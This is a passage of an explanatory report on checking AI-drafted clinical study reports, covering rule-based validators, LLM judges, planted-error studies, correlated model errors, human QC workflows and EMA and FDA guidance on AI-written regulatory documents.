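When a validator finds a problem, PROVE reports the rule, the expected and observed values, and the cell's location. A company can add its own rules using templates. For questions that depend on wording, such as whether a footnote follows the statistical analysis plan, the language model can find the relevant passage and suggest something to review, but code or a person must decide whether there is an error.

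Rules like these would have caught some of the errors in FDA's briefing documents. The percentage rule would flag the wrong count of patients from Asia and FDA's own doubtful correction for encephalopathy. In the imetelstat document, the wrong confidence interval for placebo began at 12.6, above the correct interval's upper limit of 11.5. If the table printed the estimate correctly, the estimate fell outside the wrong interval, and a validator would have flagged it.

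The wrong lymphopenia count would have passed the percentage check. PROVE could find that error only if another table or listing in the package contained the right count.

### Where to use the language model

*Graph-Driven Validation of CSR (TFLs) Using Semantic Technologies* (Hanuragav and Gopinath, 2025) describes a checker from the software company Care2Data that relies on a similar graph but uses the language model at an earlier stage. Hanuragav and Gopinath point out that a comparison script can stop working if someone renames a visit from "Screening" to "Screen". To avoid this, their system uses a mapping file that specifies what each part of a table means. A language model drafts the file from two or three sample rows, and a person reviews and tests it. Ordinary code then converts the tables and runs the checks, which include denominators, percentages and agreement between tables.

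Reviewing the mapping file is important because a mistake in it affects every value it maps. In one case the model created two different identifiers for the same patient, P001, so the program would have counted one person as two.

Care2Data gives the same result for the same tables on every run because it uses no model after the mapping is finished, but someone may have to revise the mapping when the wording changes. PROVE can use a model to match new wording as it comes up, though the model might match a label differently the next time. A company could get most of both benefits by saving the model's suggested matches and having a person approve them before the validators run.

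Hanuragav and Gopinath say that the system reduced manual QC of TFLs by "up to 75%" across three studies. This is the company's internal figure, and "up to" suggests it is the best case. They do not say how many errors the system found or missed.

### How PROVE performed

Lu and colleagues tested PROVE on ten synthetic packages, each from a simulated phase 3 lung cancer trial. They generated patient data, converted the data to SDTM and then ADaM datasets, and produced a full set of TFLs, from demographics to progression-free survival. They kept one clean copy of each package to measure false alarms, and injected 15 randomly chosen discrepancies into another copy.

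They also prepared the packages with two sets of labels. One set used the exact labels that PROVE's validators expect, and the other used different wording with a similar meaning, as might appear in tables from another company or an older trial.

Four versions of PROVE then checked the packages, differing only in how they matched labels. The simplest accepted only identical labels. A fuzzy version accepted labels with similar enough spelling. An embedding version compared labels as vectors, much as NovoScribe does with passages. The fourth used GPT-5.2 to match labels. All four used the same validators.

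With the expected labels, all four versions found every error and raised no false alarms. With the reworded labels, their average catch rates were as follows, where the stricter measure counts an error only if PROVE flagged it under the same rule the researchers used to inject it.

| Label matching | Catch rate, any applicable rule | Catch rate, same rule only |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.527 | 0.474 |
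| Fuzzy | 0.588 | 0.474 |
| Embedding | 0.527 | 0.474 |
| Language model | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The version with the language model missed one error in all ten packages, a mismatch in the survival counts. (Its lowest score for a package was 0.929, or 13 out of 14, so at least one package seems to have had fewer than 15 scored errors.) Lu and colleagues also had biostatisticians check some of the packages under a time limit. On average, the biostatisticians found fewer errors than any version of PROVE.

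The language model helped PROVE's validators find the numbers to check, but did not improve the arithmetic. Without it, most of the missed errors involved the mean and range, survival counts, confidence limits, p-values of exactly zero, or counts that should agree between tables. To check whether a mean lies within its range, a program has to recognise three separate labels, so one unfamiliar label can prevent the check. The embedding version did no better than exact matching, possibly because many labels are short abbreviations. It used a small general-purpose embedding model, so one trained on clinical text might do better.

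When labels were reworded, the exact-match version of the checker missed nearly half the errors, but about 99% of the problems it reported were real. Someone reading its output would see a short list of real errors and might conclude that it had checked everything. But if the checker can't find a row, it gives no warning about the numbers in it. It should therefore list the checks it couldn't run as well as the ones that failed.

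### What the test leaves out

The high scores apply only to errors that PROVE already has rules for. Lu and colleagues chose each discrepancy from the types the validators cover, so a perfect score with the expected labels mainly shows that the code works as intended. They acknowledge this by calling the result "within-library recall". The catch rate for real errors must be lower because some of them break no rule.

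Amgen's survival analysis originally included one docetaxel patient too many. If every table had used the same wrong count, the totals and percentages would all have agreed, so checking them against each other would not have revealed the error. Arithmetic also could not show that "or" should have been "and" in the description of the patients in the eflornithine study.

The synthetic tables were also probably easier to read than real ones, since they all came from the same program and described the same kind of cancer trial. Lu and colleagues mention merged cells, companies' own terminology and footnotes that change a denominator as problems for future work. They also propose using real QC records and published corrections to extend the rules. It would be useful to set aside some of the errors found in those sources and test PROVE on them before writing rules that cover them.

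### From tables to sentences

PROVE's experiment tested tables, but the language model in a drafting tool writes sentences. To check a sentence, a program first has to turn it into the same kind of record as a table cell. For example, "Nausea occurred in 38 of 158 patients on the drug (24.1%)" becomes an event, a treatment group, a count, a denominator and a percentage. The program can then look up the matching cell and compare the values.

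This extra step can introduce mistakes. The program has to assign each count to the right side effect in a sentence like "Nausea and headache occurred in 38 and 30 patients, respectively". When a sentence begins "In this group", it has to find the group's name earlier in the text. If it gets either wrong, it may flag a correct sentence or accept a wrong number because it happens to match an unrelated cell.

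Claims without numbers need a different kind of record. "Nausea was more common on the drug than on placebo" becomes a comparison between 24.1% and 11.4%, which a program can easily test once it has both values. To check "Nausea was the most common adverse event", the program has to sort the whole column. PROVE's 0.993 doesn't cover checks of this kind, so a company can't use it as the expected catch rate for a drafted CSR.

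A drafting tool that creates links as it writes makes much of the extra step unnecessary. Each link records which field the value came from, so the tool can check whether the treatment group in the sentence matches the one in the link. This approach depends on accurate links, and the words around the numbers still need a separate check.

Nam and colleagues provide some evidence on written text, though from journal papers rather than CSRs. The MedSci Skills toolkit runs 21 programmed checks between the stages of writing, and if one fails, it stops until someone deals with the problem. The researchers injected 27 defects, one at a time, into the three papers and a small synthetic file. The checks found all 27 and did not raise the corresponding alarm on the clean versions. A language model given a single general prompt to list every problem it could find caught 11.

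The difference is less impressive given the kinds of defects involved. Fourteen concerned style or the quality of the analysis code, and the model found two of these. Some, such as too many dashes, were things a general reviewer would not consider errors. Others were in code the model could not see, because it was given only the paper's text. The programs found all 13 of the remaining defects and the model found 9. Two of the model's four misses were in the reference file, which it was not given either.

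Only three of the 27 defects were in the group covering numbers and patient counts. The programs found all three and the model found two. Three defects are far too few to compare the methods on the errors that matter most in a CSR. The researchers also used one model, one prompt and one run, so the model might have found more with a better prompt or several runs.

The checks found some real problems in the papers before anyone injected errors. One paper used a survey that had measured people at a single point in time, but its conclusion described what would happen to them later. A check flagged the wording, and the toolkit then limited the claim to an association. Another check gave a false alarm on the same paper because it was written for a baseline table that grouped people differently, and a fixed rule gives the same answer every time, even when its assumptions don't fit the document.

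PROVE and MedSci Skills have been tested only by the people who built them. Nam is the main developer of MedSci Skills and founded the organisation that releases it, a conflict of interest disclosed in the paper. Even honest developers who plant errors will naturally think of the ones they wrote rules for, so their tools will do well. A more informative test would have someone else choose the errors without seeing the rules.

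Even a perfect set of rules would leave some sentences unchecked. If the invented trial's draft called the drug "generally well tolerated", a program could link the phrase to the safety table and confirm every number in the paragraph, but it could not calculate whether the phrase was fair when three patients had stopped treatment because of liver injury.

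## Using language models to check the draft

A language model used to check a draft is called an LLM judge. It can compare a phrase such as "generally well tolerated" with the safety table and assess whether the phrase is fair. It is more flexible than a programmed check because it can assess any sentence, with or without numbers. But it can be wrong, and it may give a different answer on the next run.

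### How an LLM judge works

The judge, or another model, first splits the draft into separate claims. In the invented trial, "Nausea was more common on the drug than on placebo and resolved as patients adjusted" contains two claims. A program then pairs each claim with the source text that should support it, here the nausea row of the safety table. The judge reads each pair and labels the claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. It should label the comparison supported and the claim that nausea resolved unsupported, since no table covers it. If the draft had said that nausea was less common on the drug, the correct label would be "contradicted". People then review the claims labeled contradicted or unsupported.

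*Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) contains a typical prompt of this kind. The prompt also requires the judge to copy the exact sentence that supports each claim. This is useful for a CSR because a program can confirm that the quoted words exist in the source and a reviewer can see what the judge relied on.

Two scores summarise the results:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

contradiction = contradicted claims ÷ all claims

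If a safety section has 50 claims, of which 47 are supported, one is contradicted and two are unsupported, its faithfulness is 94% and its contradiction score is 2%. Both scores count a wrong number of deaths the same as a wrong visit date. They also don't measure omissions, so a draft that leaves out the three liver injuries can still have a faithfulness of 100%.

Faithfulness scores also depend on which model is the judge. In *EJAI* (2026), which describes an AI tool for debating the environmental effects of data centres, GPT-4o flagged 3.8% of 185 claims as unsupported, while the newer GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.5% of the same claims. Human raters flagged 9.5%.

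GPT-4o agreed with the human raters 90.0% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other (88.6%). This is poor evidence that GPT-4o can find errors, because the raters accepted about 90% of the claims, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them about as often.

### Resaro's test of iRAP

Resaro used an LLM judge to test iRAP, Merck's drafting tool, on a single CSR for a publicly available trial. Resaro did not have the protocol and TFLs that iRAP had worked from, so a tester rebuilt them by hand from the finished report, using its tables, its narratives and the sections that followed the protocol. According to the AI Verify Foundation, this took about a week.

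The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date, with a prompt written for the task. It compared each AI-written passage with the rebuilt input and scored faithfulness, contradiction and prompt alignment (whether the passage followed the instructions in iRAP's prompt library). People then reviewed the flagged passages alongside their inputs and found the judge "generally reliable". The case study does not give the number of passages, flags or confirmed errors.

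Even with those numbers, the test could not have given a catch rate, because people did not review the passages the judge had approved. Suppose the report contained 20 errors and the judge flagged eight of them and nothing else. The reviewers would have confirmed all eight and calculated a precision of 100%, without learning that the judge had missed the other 12. Resaro could have estimated the misses by having someone check a random sample of the approved passages, or by planting errors in the report before the judge checked it.

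Rebuilding the source from the report can also hide errors made before the report was finished. If iRAP had used the interim safety table, the report would have said that 31 of 158 patients had nausea, rather than 38. The tester would have copied the 31 into the rebuilt source, and the judge would have found that the two agreed. The test can only reveal such an error if another part of the report contradicts it. If the report had left out the liver injuries, the rebuilt source would have left them out too. Resaro's broad definition of hallucination covered such omissions, but its test could not have found this one.

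A drug company that tests its own tool has the original inputs, so it can avoid this problem. Resaro had planned to use the original inputs but changed the design because access to the data was restricted.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

Better evidence on catch rates comes from peer review, where researchers have planted errors in scientific papers and asked models to review them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak replaced it with a harder one, partly by deleting important information. Of the eleven systems tested, GPT-5.5 caught the most errors (71) and Reviewer3, a commercial tool, caught the fewest (30).

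Together, the systems caught 93 errors and missed seven, all of them omissions. For example, one paper no longer included its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that it was missing.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, or about seven comments per error. Many of the other comments may have been correct, since the papers had flaws of their own, but Litvak did not check them. Litvak made the test harder after the models did well on it, so 71% is not a good estimate of how many ordinary mistakes they would catch. Litvak used a language model to match comments to the planted errors and checked only some of the results.

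In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) also measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, and also had twelve AI systems review clean copies. They graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might change a second decimal place, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to 115.

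Blatant errors were usually easier to find. In the astrophysics papers, ten of the systems caught 54% of the subtle numerical errors on average and 72% of the blatant ones. The other two, both small open models, found almost nothing. However, the systems found typos, which counted as subtle, more often than contradictions between a paper's methods and results, which counted as clear. A test on CSRs should therefore record separately how serious each error is and how hard it is to find.

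Results depended heavily on the model and prompt. The table gives the share of planted errors that each model found in the astrophysics papers. The figure in brackets is the share of its flags on clean copies that were false alarms.

| Model | One-sentence prompt | 471-word checklist | Full instructions (5,946 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% (8.7%) | 68.9% (17.1%) | 61.3% (3.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% (1.0%) | 52.5% (19.3%) | 53.3% (5.2%) |
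| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% (7.0%) | 20.9% (27.3%) | 37.3% (5.6%) |

For two of the models, the short checklist gave most of the improvement but also many more false alarms. GPT-5.5 found fewer errors with the longest prompt than with the checklist. A company therefore can't assume that longer instructions are better, and should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

The citation errors most resemble errors in a CSR, because finding them can require comparing a sentence with another document. In the astrophysics papers, eleven of the systems each caught at most 27% of these errors. The exception was Skepthical, a system Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, which caught 47%. It always retrieves the cited papers and gives them to a model. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did.

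Skepthical had no such lead on the machine-learning papers, apparently because that literature was already in the models' training data. The results of an unpublished trial won't be, so the astrophysics result is probably the better guide for CSRs. It suggests that a company should send the judge the relevant table with every claim, instead of leaving the judge to find it. The company should also have every claim checked, because Skepthical missed errors mainly when its citation module, which selects only the most important claims, left them out.

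In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to find mistakes in AI research papers, with a second GPT-5 call to remove false alarms. They planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60%. In a separate sample of 60 papers, they reviewed 316 of its flags and confirmed 263 as real mistakes, a precision of 83%. The second call may have discarded some real errors along with the false alarms, but the paper does not give the catch rate without it.

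These percentages can't predict catch rates for CSRs. A checker that has the trial tables should catch more wrong counts than a peer reviewer who never sees the data. But Zubeldia and colleagues used papers of no more than 20 pages, and a CSR is far longer. Many of the planted errors also concerned equations or citations, which matter less in a CSR. Omissions will probably be hard to catch in CSRs too, and the choice of model and prompt will probably still have a large effect. A company should still check arithmetic with ordinary code, which found all the numerical defects in the small test of MedSci Skills.

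### How the instruction changes the error count

The most careful measurement of a judge's instruction comes from a study of AI scribes, tools that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had three commercial scribes write 565 notes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors, and 5,898 were important enough to go to a panel of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. A third model settled disagreements. The panel accepted 618 as errors, and 31% of the notes had at least one.

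Each model on the panel had a strict instruction to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to do so. Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 judge 1,295 of the candidates, from 115 of the notes, again with a lenient instruction to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor or arguable. The evidence and settings stayed the same.

| Judge | Instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one accepted error |
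|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of notes that Claude Opus 5 accepted from 9.3% to 79.0%. A vendor could claim that 28% of the same notes contained an error, and a competitor could claim 97%.

Fox and colleagues do not treat either figure as the true rate. Two clinicians reviewed a total of 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected. They did not know which candidates these were, and they judged all 13 to be real errors. This suggests that the strict instruction was too strict. But one clinician called 29 of 30 items real and the other 16 of 16, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

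The strict panel accepted 32% of candidate errors involving a wrong dose or measured value, but only 6% of omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter had been rejected because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The same could easily happen with a CSR. If a death is in the safety section but missing from the synopsis, a judge that searches the whole report will find it and may dismiss the omission.

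A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), recommends giving the judge a list of facts and asking whether each one is present, instead of asking what is missing. For the invented trial, one question would be whether the draft reports that three patients stopped treatment because of liver injury. In the clinical notes, this method caught many omissions, but the judge still missed some when the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. For a CSR, the question should therefore name the section where the fact belongs. Someone also has to compile the list from the tables, since a list made from the draft would have the same gaps.

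If people will review every flag, a fairly lenient instruction makes sense, because they can dismiss a false alarm but will probably never see an error the judge misses. They will have more flags to read, though. In the scribe notes, the lenient instruction produced 8.9 accepted errors per note, compared with 1.2 from the strict panel.

A company that uses several judges still has to choose a standard. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out that a majority vote combines the judges' different thresholds, and recommends comparing their verdicts with a set of examples with known answers. A company could make such a set from old CSRs, using both correct passages and planted errors.

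### Whether a related checker misses the same errors

A company might use the same model to write and check a clinical study report (CSR), or use two models from one developer. If the drafting and checking models share a weakness, the checker may miss the mistakes that the drafting model tends to make.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This was more common when the models came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. It was also more common when both models were accurate, so switching to another developer's best model may help less than one would hope.

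*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of automated judge, even with the vendors' more advanced models. Some of the correlation may reflect disagreement among the human raters rather than mistakes by the judges.

Different systems' misses seem to overlap less when the task is to find planted errors. In Litvak's test, the best system missed 29 errors, but at least one other system found 22 of them. Zubeldia and colleagues compared Skepthical with Claude Code, both with full instructions, on the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical missed 20% and Claude Code missed 9%. Both would have missed about 2% of the errors if their misses were independent (0.20 × 0.09), and 9% if their misses overlapped completely. The correlation between their misses was 0.04, close to the zero expected for independent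 misses.

Both systems used Claude Opus 4.7, although Skepthical also used models from OpenAI and Google, so a different procedure may reduce the overlap even when the model is partly the same. But there were only 45 numerical errors, so the comparison is between about one shared miss and four. Across all error types, the correlation was 0.27, so the two systems shared some weaknesses.

A judge might also favour text from a related model. Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that the models judging whether each review had found the planted errors favoured reviews by models from their own developer. This is only partly reassuring, because those judges had a record of each planted error. Their verdicts had correlations with each other of 0.90 to 0.93, compared with only 0.32 to 0.58 when similar panels had to decide without such a record whether a flagged problem was real.

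Models can reject their own work when instructed to. In the scribe audit, Claude Opus 5 proposed all the candidate errors and then rejected about 91% of them under the strict instruction.

None of these tests had a model check a CSR that it had written itself, so the size of the risk is unknown. The risk probably depends on the cause of the error. A model that swapped two digits while writing has a good chance of detecting the mistake when it compares the sentence with the table, but one that misread a column heading may well misread it again. A judge from any developer will miss a parsing error if it gets only the parsed tables, so a company that buys a second model should give it the originals too.

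## The human check and what regulators ask of it

After the programmed checks and the LLM judge have finished, a person receives the draft, its source links and a list of flags. Someone at the company eventually has to sign the report. Most of the steps in between are the same as for a CSR that a medical writer wrote, but several need to change when nobody on the team wrote the text.

### From flagged draft to signed report

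The reviewer should first confirm that the tool worked from the final tables by comparing the stored hash of each input file with the hash of the final version. If the tool used an interim table, the links, the programmed checks and the judge's results may all match the wrong numbers, and a QC reader who follows the links will accept them too. Comparing the hashes is quick and can save many hours of checking against the wrong source.

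The reviewer then decides whether each flag is a real error, a false alarm or a question for an expert. The reviewer can settle a flag on "Nausea was less common on the drug than on placebo" by checking the table, but should send a flag on "generally well tolerated" to a physician. The reviewer also needs the list of checks that could not run.

QC against the sources comes next and has to cover unflagged text too. The QC reader confirms that each number comes from the right row, column and population. In the conference session that AMWA Northern California summarised, Joshua Kim also said that source links do not remove the need for this check. The reader then works from the tables and the protocol to the text to look for omissions, such as the three liver injuries in the invented trial.

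The statistician, the physician and the other experts read for interpretation. With an AI draft, they may do better to note the most important findings in the main tables before they open the text. A physician who did this for that trial would probably write down the liver injuries and then notice that the draft never mentions them. One who starts with the draft sees nausea and headache first, and may keep thinking about those. However, reading the tables first takes more of the physician's time.

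Resolving comments is harder without a writer to ask. If reviewers ask the model instead, its answer also needs checking. Kim recommends that companies define who is responsible at each handoff when people and AI have both contributed. Otherwise, if the statistician wants one wording and the physician another, nobody may have clear authority to choose. Kim also notes that people on the same team disagree about what counts as confident enough, and that a tool that marks its output as uncertain does not remove the disagreement.

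Every correction then needs its own check. If an editor changes 83 to 38 in the safety section, someone has to confirm the new number and look for the old one in the synopsis and the conclusions. If the editor asks the model to rewrite the paragraph, any sentence in it may have changed, and the earlier QC no longer covers it. A program can compare the two versions and list every changed sentence. The company can also rerun the programmed checks on the whole report, which takes almost no effort. FDA's doubtful new entry for encephalopathy in the myeloma document suggests that corrections do go wrong.

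The last step is the signature, which covers the whole report, including any part that nobody read closely. The record behind it should identify the version of the draft and of each source table, the model and its instructions, who checked each section, and the decision on each flag. *FDA Moves On Two Fronts*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, recommends audit trails which show that human reviewers actively find and resolve gaps in AI-written content. Kim pointed out that a trail detailed enough to be useful can take as long to review as the document itself. A company could keep the full log for inspectors and give the signatory a short summary of the open questions and the checks that did not run.

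Even a perfect audit trail doesn't show how many errors the reviewer missed. A reviewer who logged 40 corrections may have missed another 40 errors, and a log with no corrections could come from a clean draft or from someone who approved every page without checking it.

### How much to check

Kim mainly proposes matching the depth of review to the risk of each document or section. The ethics section of a CSR is low-risk because it is mostly template text and needs little judgement, whereas the clinical overview and the summary of clinical efficacy need the most review because they interpret what the data mean. Kim wants teams to have clear criteria for what gets a full review and what gets a spot-check, because AI produces text faster than most review workflows can handle. This is one practitioner's proposal, published by a regional chapter of the American Medical Writers Association, and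 the summary contains no data on how well it works.

A plan of this kind for the invented trial might look like this:

| Part of the report | Where the text comes from | QC against source | Expert reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and consent | Stored text with a few inserted details | Every inserted detail, and a spot-check of the rest | Brief |
| Design and endpoints | Protocol and statistical analysis plan | Every definition | Statistician and physician |
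| Efficacy and safety results | TFLs | Every statement, and a search of the tables for omissions | Statistician and physician |
| Discussion and conclusions | The model's own wording, based on the results | Every number | All the experts |

The case against spot-checks is that they will usually miss a rare error. Suppose the low-risk sections contain 600 statements, one of which is wrong, and a reviewer checks 60 at random. The wrong statement has a 10% chance of being in the sample, so the reviewer will miss it nine times out of ten. If there are several errors, the chance of missing all of them is approximately:

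chance of missing every error ≈ (1 − share of statements checked)^(number of errors)

The chance that a spot-check misses every error is 59% with five errors and 12% with 20. A spot-check is therefore fairly likely to catch a fault that repeats, such as a shifted column that makes 20 sentences wrong, but will probably miss a single wrong date.

This calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer's catch rate is 60%, the chance of finding the single error falls from 10% to 6% (0.10 × 0.60).

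A reviewer who finds no errors in a random sample of 60 statements can reasonably conclude that the section isn't full of mistakes, but not that it is free of them. Even if 28 of the 600 statements were wrong, about 1 in 20 such samples would contain no errors.

Rare errors in low-risk sections sometimes matter. A company might classify the description of the patients as low-risk because a tool could copy most of it from the protocol, but a mistake such as the wrong "or" in FDA's eflornithine document changes which patients the results apply to. A section's risk rating reflects what usually goes wrong there, and an unusual error may have much worse consequences.

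Reviewers who check everything by hand may spend a day on template text, which leaves less time for the safety section. The company can instead use different checks for different kinds of content. A program can compare all the inserted numbers and dates in every section with their sources. A person can check a stored passage in full when the company first approves it, and later reviewers then only need to confirm that nobody has changed the wording and that the passage suits the new trial. Spot-checks are easiest to defend for the remaining content, provided that someone picks the sample at random and a serious error in it triggers a full check.

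### Who checks, and what they look for

Kim recommends having different people draft and verify a document. In an AI workflow, the drafter is whoever selected the sources, ran the tool and edited the output. That person knows what each sentence was supposed to mean and may read it that way even when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is another reason for a second reader, although the second reader may have it too.

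The drafter already knows which tables the tool received and where it performed poorly, so a drawback of using a separate reviewer is that the reviewer has to learn this. A short handover note would help, as long as it doesn't identify any sections as fine.

Kim also wants checklists made for AI drafts, because their errors differ from a human writer's. The summary lists three types: fabricated confidence, misread source data and incorrect endpoint definitions. Incorrect definitions are easy to overlook. If a draft defined progression-free survival as the time until the tumour grows, leaving out deaths, a QC reader could verify every survival figure and still miss the error. A useful checklist would include comparing each definition with the statistical analysis plan, separately from checking the numbers.

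A checklist will need revision when the company changes the model or the prompts. For example, if AutoIND's developers made the missing dose-formulation analysis a required field, a checklist item about it would soon become a formality, and reviewers would do better to look for the errors the new version makes.

### Good clinical practice

The duty to report a trial properly is the same whether a person or an AI writes the report. Good clinical practice (GCP) is the international standard for trials in people, and its current edition is the ICH guideline E6(R3). The EU version is EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Its principles and first annex took effect in the EU in July 2025, and a second annex, which covers topics such as remote data collection, takes effect in January 2027.

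E6(R3) applies to trials that companies intend to submit to regulators, and it defines "trial conduct" as running from planning to reporting, so writing the CSR comes under GCP. The guideline is neutral about technology by design. A company may therefore use a language model, but the company's reported results must still be reliable.

The word "reliable" is new in the definition. The previous edition described GCP as assuring that data and reported results are "credible and accurate", according to the Association of Clinical Research Professionals' *ICH E6(R2) to ICH E6(R3) Comparison* (ACRP, 2025). The change probably doesn't make inaccurate reports more acceptable. In a presentation on the new edition, EMA (2025) described the edition's data governance section as guidance for investigators and sponsors on managing data integrity to allow accurate reporting, verification and interpretation.

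Another of the guideline's principles is that computerised systems used in trials should be fit for purpose, with validation based on risk where appropriate. This seems to cover a tool that drafts the CSR. The guideline also encourages a proportionate, risk-based approach to trials, which gives some support to Kim's risk levels. That does not mean a company may skip checking a section because it has rated it low-risk.

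### How far the guidance on AI covers a CSR

EMA addresses model-written text most directly in its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024). EMA says companies that use AI to draft, edit, translate or review product information should do so under "close human supervision". It warns that language models are prone to "plausible but erroneous or incomplete output", and therefore expects companies to have quality review mechanisms to ensure that all model-generated text is factually and syntactically correct before they submit it.

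Product information means documents such as the approved description of a drug for doctors and the leaflet for patients. A CSR isn't product information, so the passage does not strictly apply to it. But some product information ultimately comes from it, so it would be odd for EMA to accept less care with the CSR. A company can sensibly guess that an inspector would want the same supervision for AI-drafted CSRs.

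In this passage, EMA mentions incomplete output as a risk, but its standard requires only factual and syntactic correctness. Reviewers who took that standard literally would pass the invented draft that leaves out the liver injuries.

Under the reflection paper's more general guidance on clinical trials, the sponsor is responsible for ensuring that its models, datasets and data processing are fit for purpose and meet legal, scientific and regulatory standards. If an AI use could have a high regulatory impact and EMA has not qualified the method, regulators may ask for the model's architecture, training data, and development and testing logs. A company that buys access to a commercial language model may not be able to supply all of these.

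EMA also treats models that transform, analyse or interpret trial data as part of the statistical analysis. In a late-stage trial, the company should describe them in the statistical analysis plan and freeze them before anyone sees the unblinded data. EMA was probably thinking of models that produce the results, such as one that reads scans, because the surrounding text is about statistical inference. But "interpretation" could also include a language model that writes the conclusions of a CSR, so a company that lets a model draft the discussion might want to ask EMA. EMA's *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* doesn't cover this question, because EMA wrote it for regulatory authorities that use these models themselves.

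The main text in the United States is FDA's January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It proposes seven steps for showing that an AI model is credible enough for a particular use. The company defines the question, the model's role and the risk, then plans and carries out an assessment, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

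FDA's guidance excludes AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as "drafting/writing a regulatory submission", only when that use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

This could mean that FDA considers drafting a clerical task and lists it as an example of one that meets the condition. It could also mean that drafting is outside the guidance only when it meets the condition in practice, which a tool that can take a count from the wrong table might not. The first reading fits the list better, since the other examples are internal workflows and resource allocation. The second fits the purpose of the condition, since a wrong number in a CSR can affect what FDA concludes about a drug. FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure whether the guidance covers their use.

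The industry group BIO supports leaving operational uses out, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Others want clearer boundaries. In December 2025, *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach* (Eglovitch, 2025) described a legal conference where experts wanted FDA to explain how it will regulate language models that companies use to develop or make a product but that are not part of the product.

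FDA has not finalized the guidance. In June 2026, its web page still called the guidance a draft and "not for implementation". It was still a draft in mid-October, according to *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026) by IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug makers. Even a final guidance would contain recommendations, not legal requirements, except where it cites an existing law or regulation.

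If FDA did apply the seven steps to a drafting tool, the human check would become part of the argument for the tool's credibility. A company would presumably say that the risk is low because a QC reader compares every statement with the tables. FDA could reasonably ask how the company knows that the reader notices errors.

EMA and FDA came closer to addressing that question in January 2026, when they jointly published ten principles in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Under the eighth, performance assessments should evaluate "the complete system including human-AI interactions". For a drafting workflow, that system would include the reviewer, so testing the model alone would not be enough. Other principles cover a clearly defined role for the AI, traceable documentation of data sources, and periodic re-evaluation.

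These principles also cover only AI that companies use "to generate or analyse evidence". Whether a CSR draft counts as generated evidence is about as unclear as the FDA exclusion. The principles are also not binding. *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes some of their contents as "mandatory prerequisites", but the regulators describe the principles as a foundation for developing good practice, which may later inform guidelines.

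### The Purolea warning letter

FDA has cited one company for failing to review documents that AI wrote, though the documents concerned manufacturing. It sent the warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs on April 2, 2026. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA wrote that a company using AI this way must review the documents to ensure they are accurate and comply with manufacturing rules. It called the failure to do so a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), part of a regulation on the duties of a manufacturer's quality unit.

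The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. The owner replied that she had not known of the requirement because the AI agent "never told" her. This omission had a legal consequence, and a careful reading of the AI's documents would not have revealed it to someone who didn't already know the rules.

Purolea is an extreme case. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. It has since stopped making drugs. The lawyer James Boiani called the case "a traditional action where AI is heavily involved" in BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*. Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) explains that earlier FDA warning letters involving AI concerned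 whether an AI system was itself a medical device.

FDA told Purolea that a representative of its quality unit must in future review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Michael Davis, the acting head of FDA's drug centre, later made the same demand of manufacturers in general, adding that the reviewer must be an expert. Taken literally, "any output" means that spot-checks are not enough. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the questions of how much review FDA requires and whether a company could review less if it had shown its tool to be reliable. Without an answer, the article argues, staff who may be held responsible for violations have little reason to reduce their checking.

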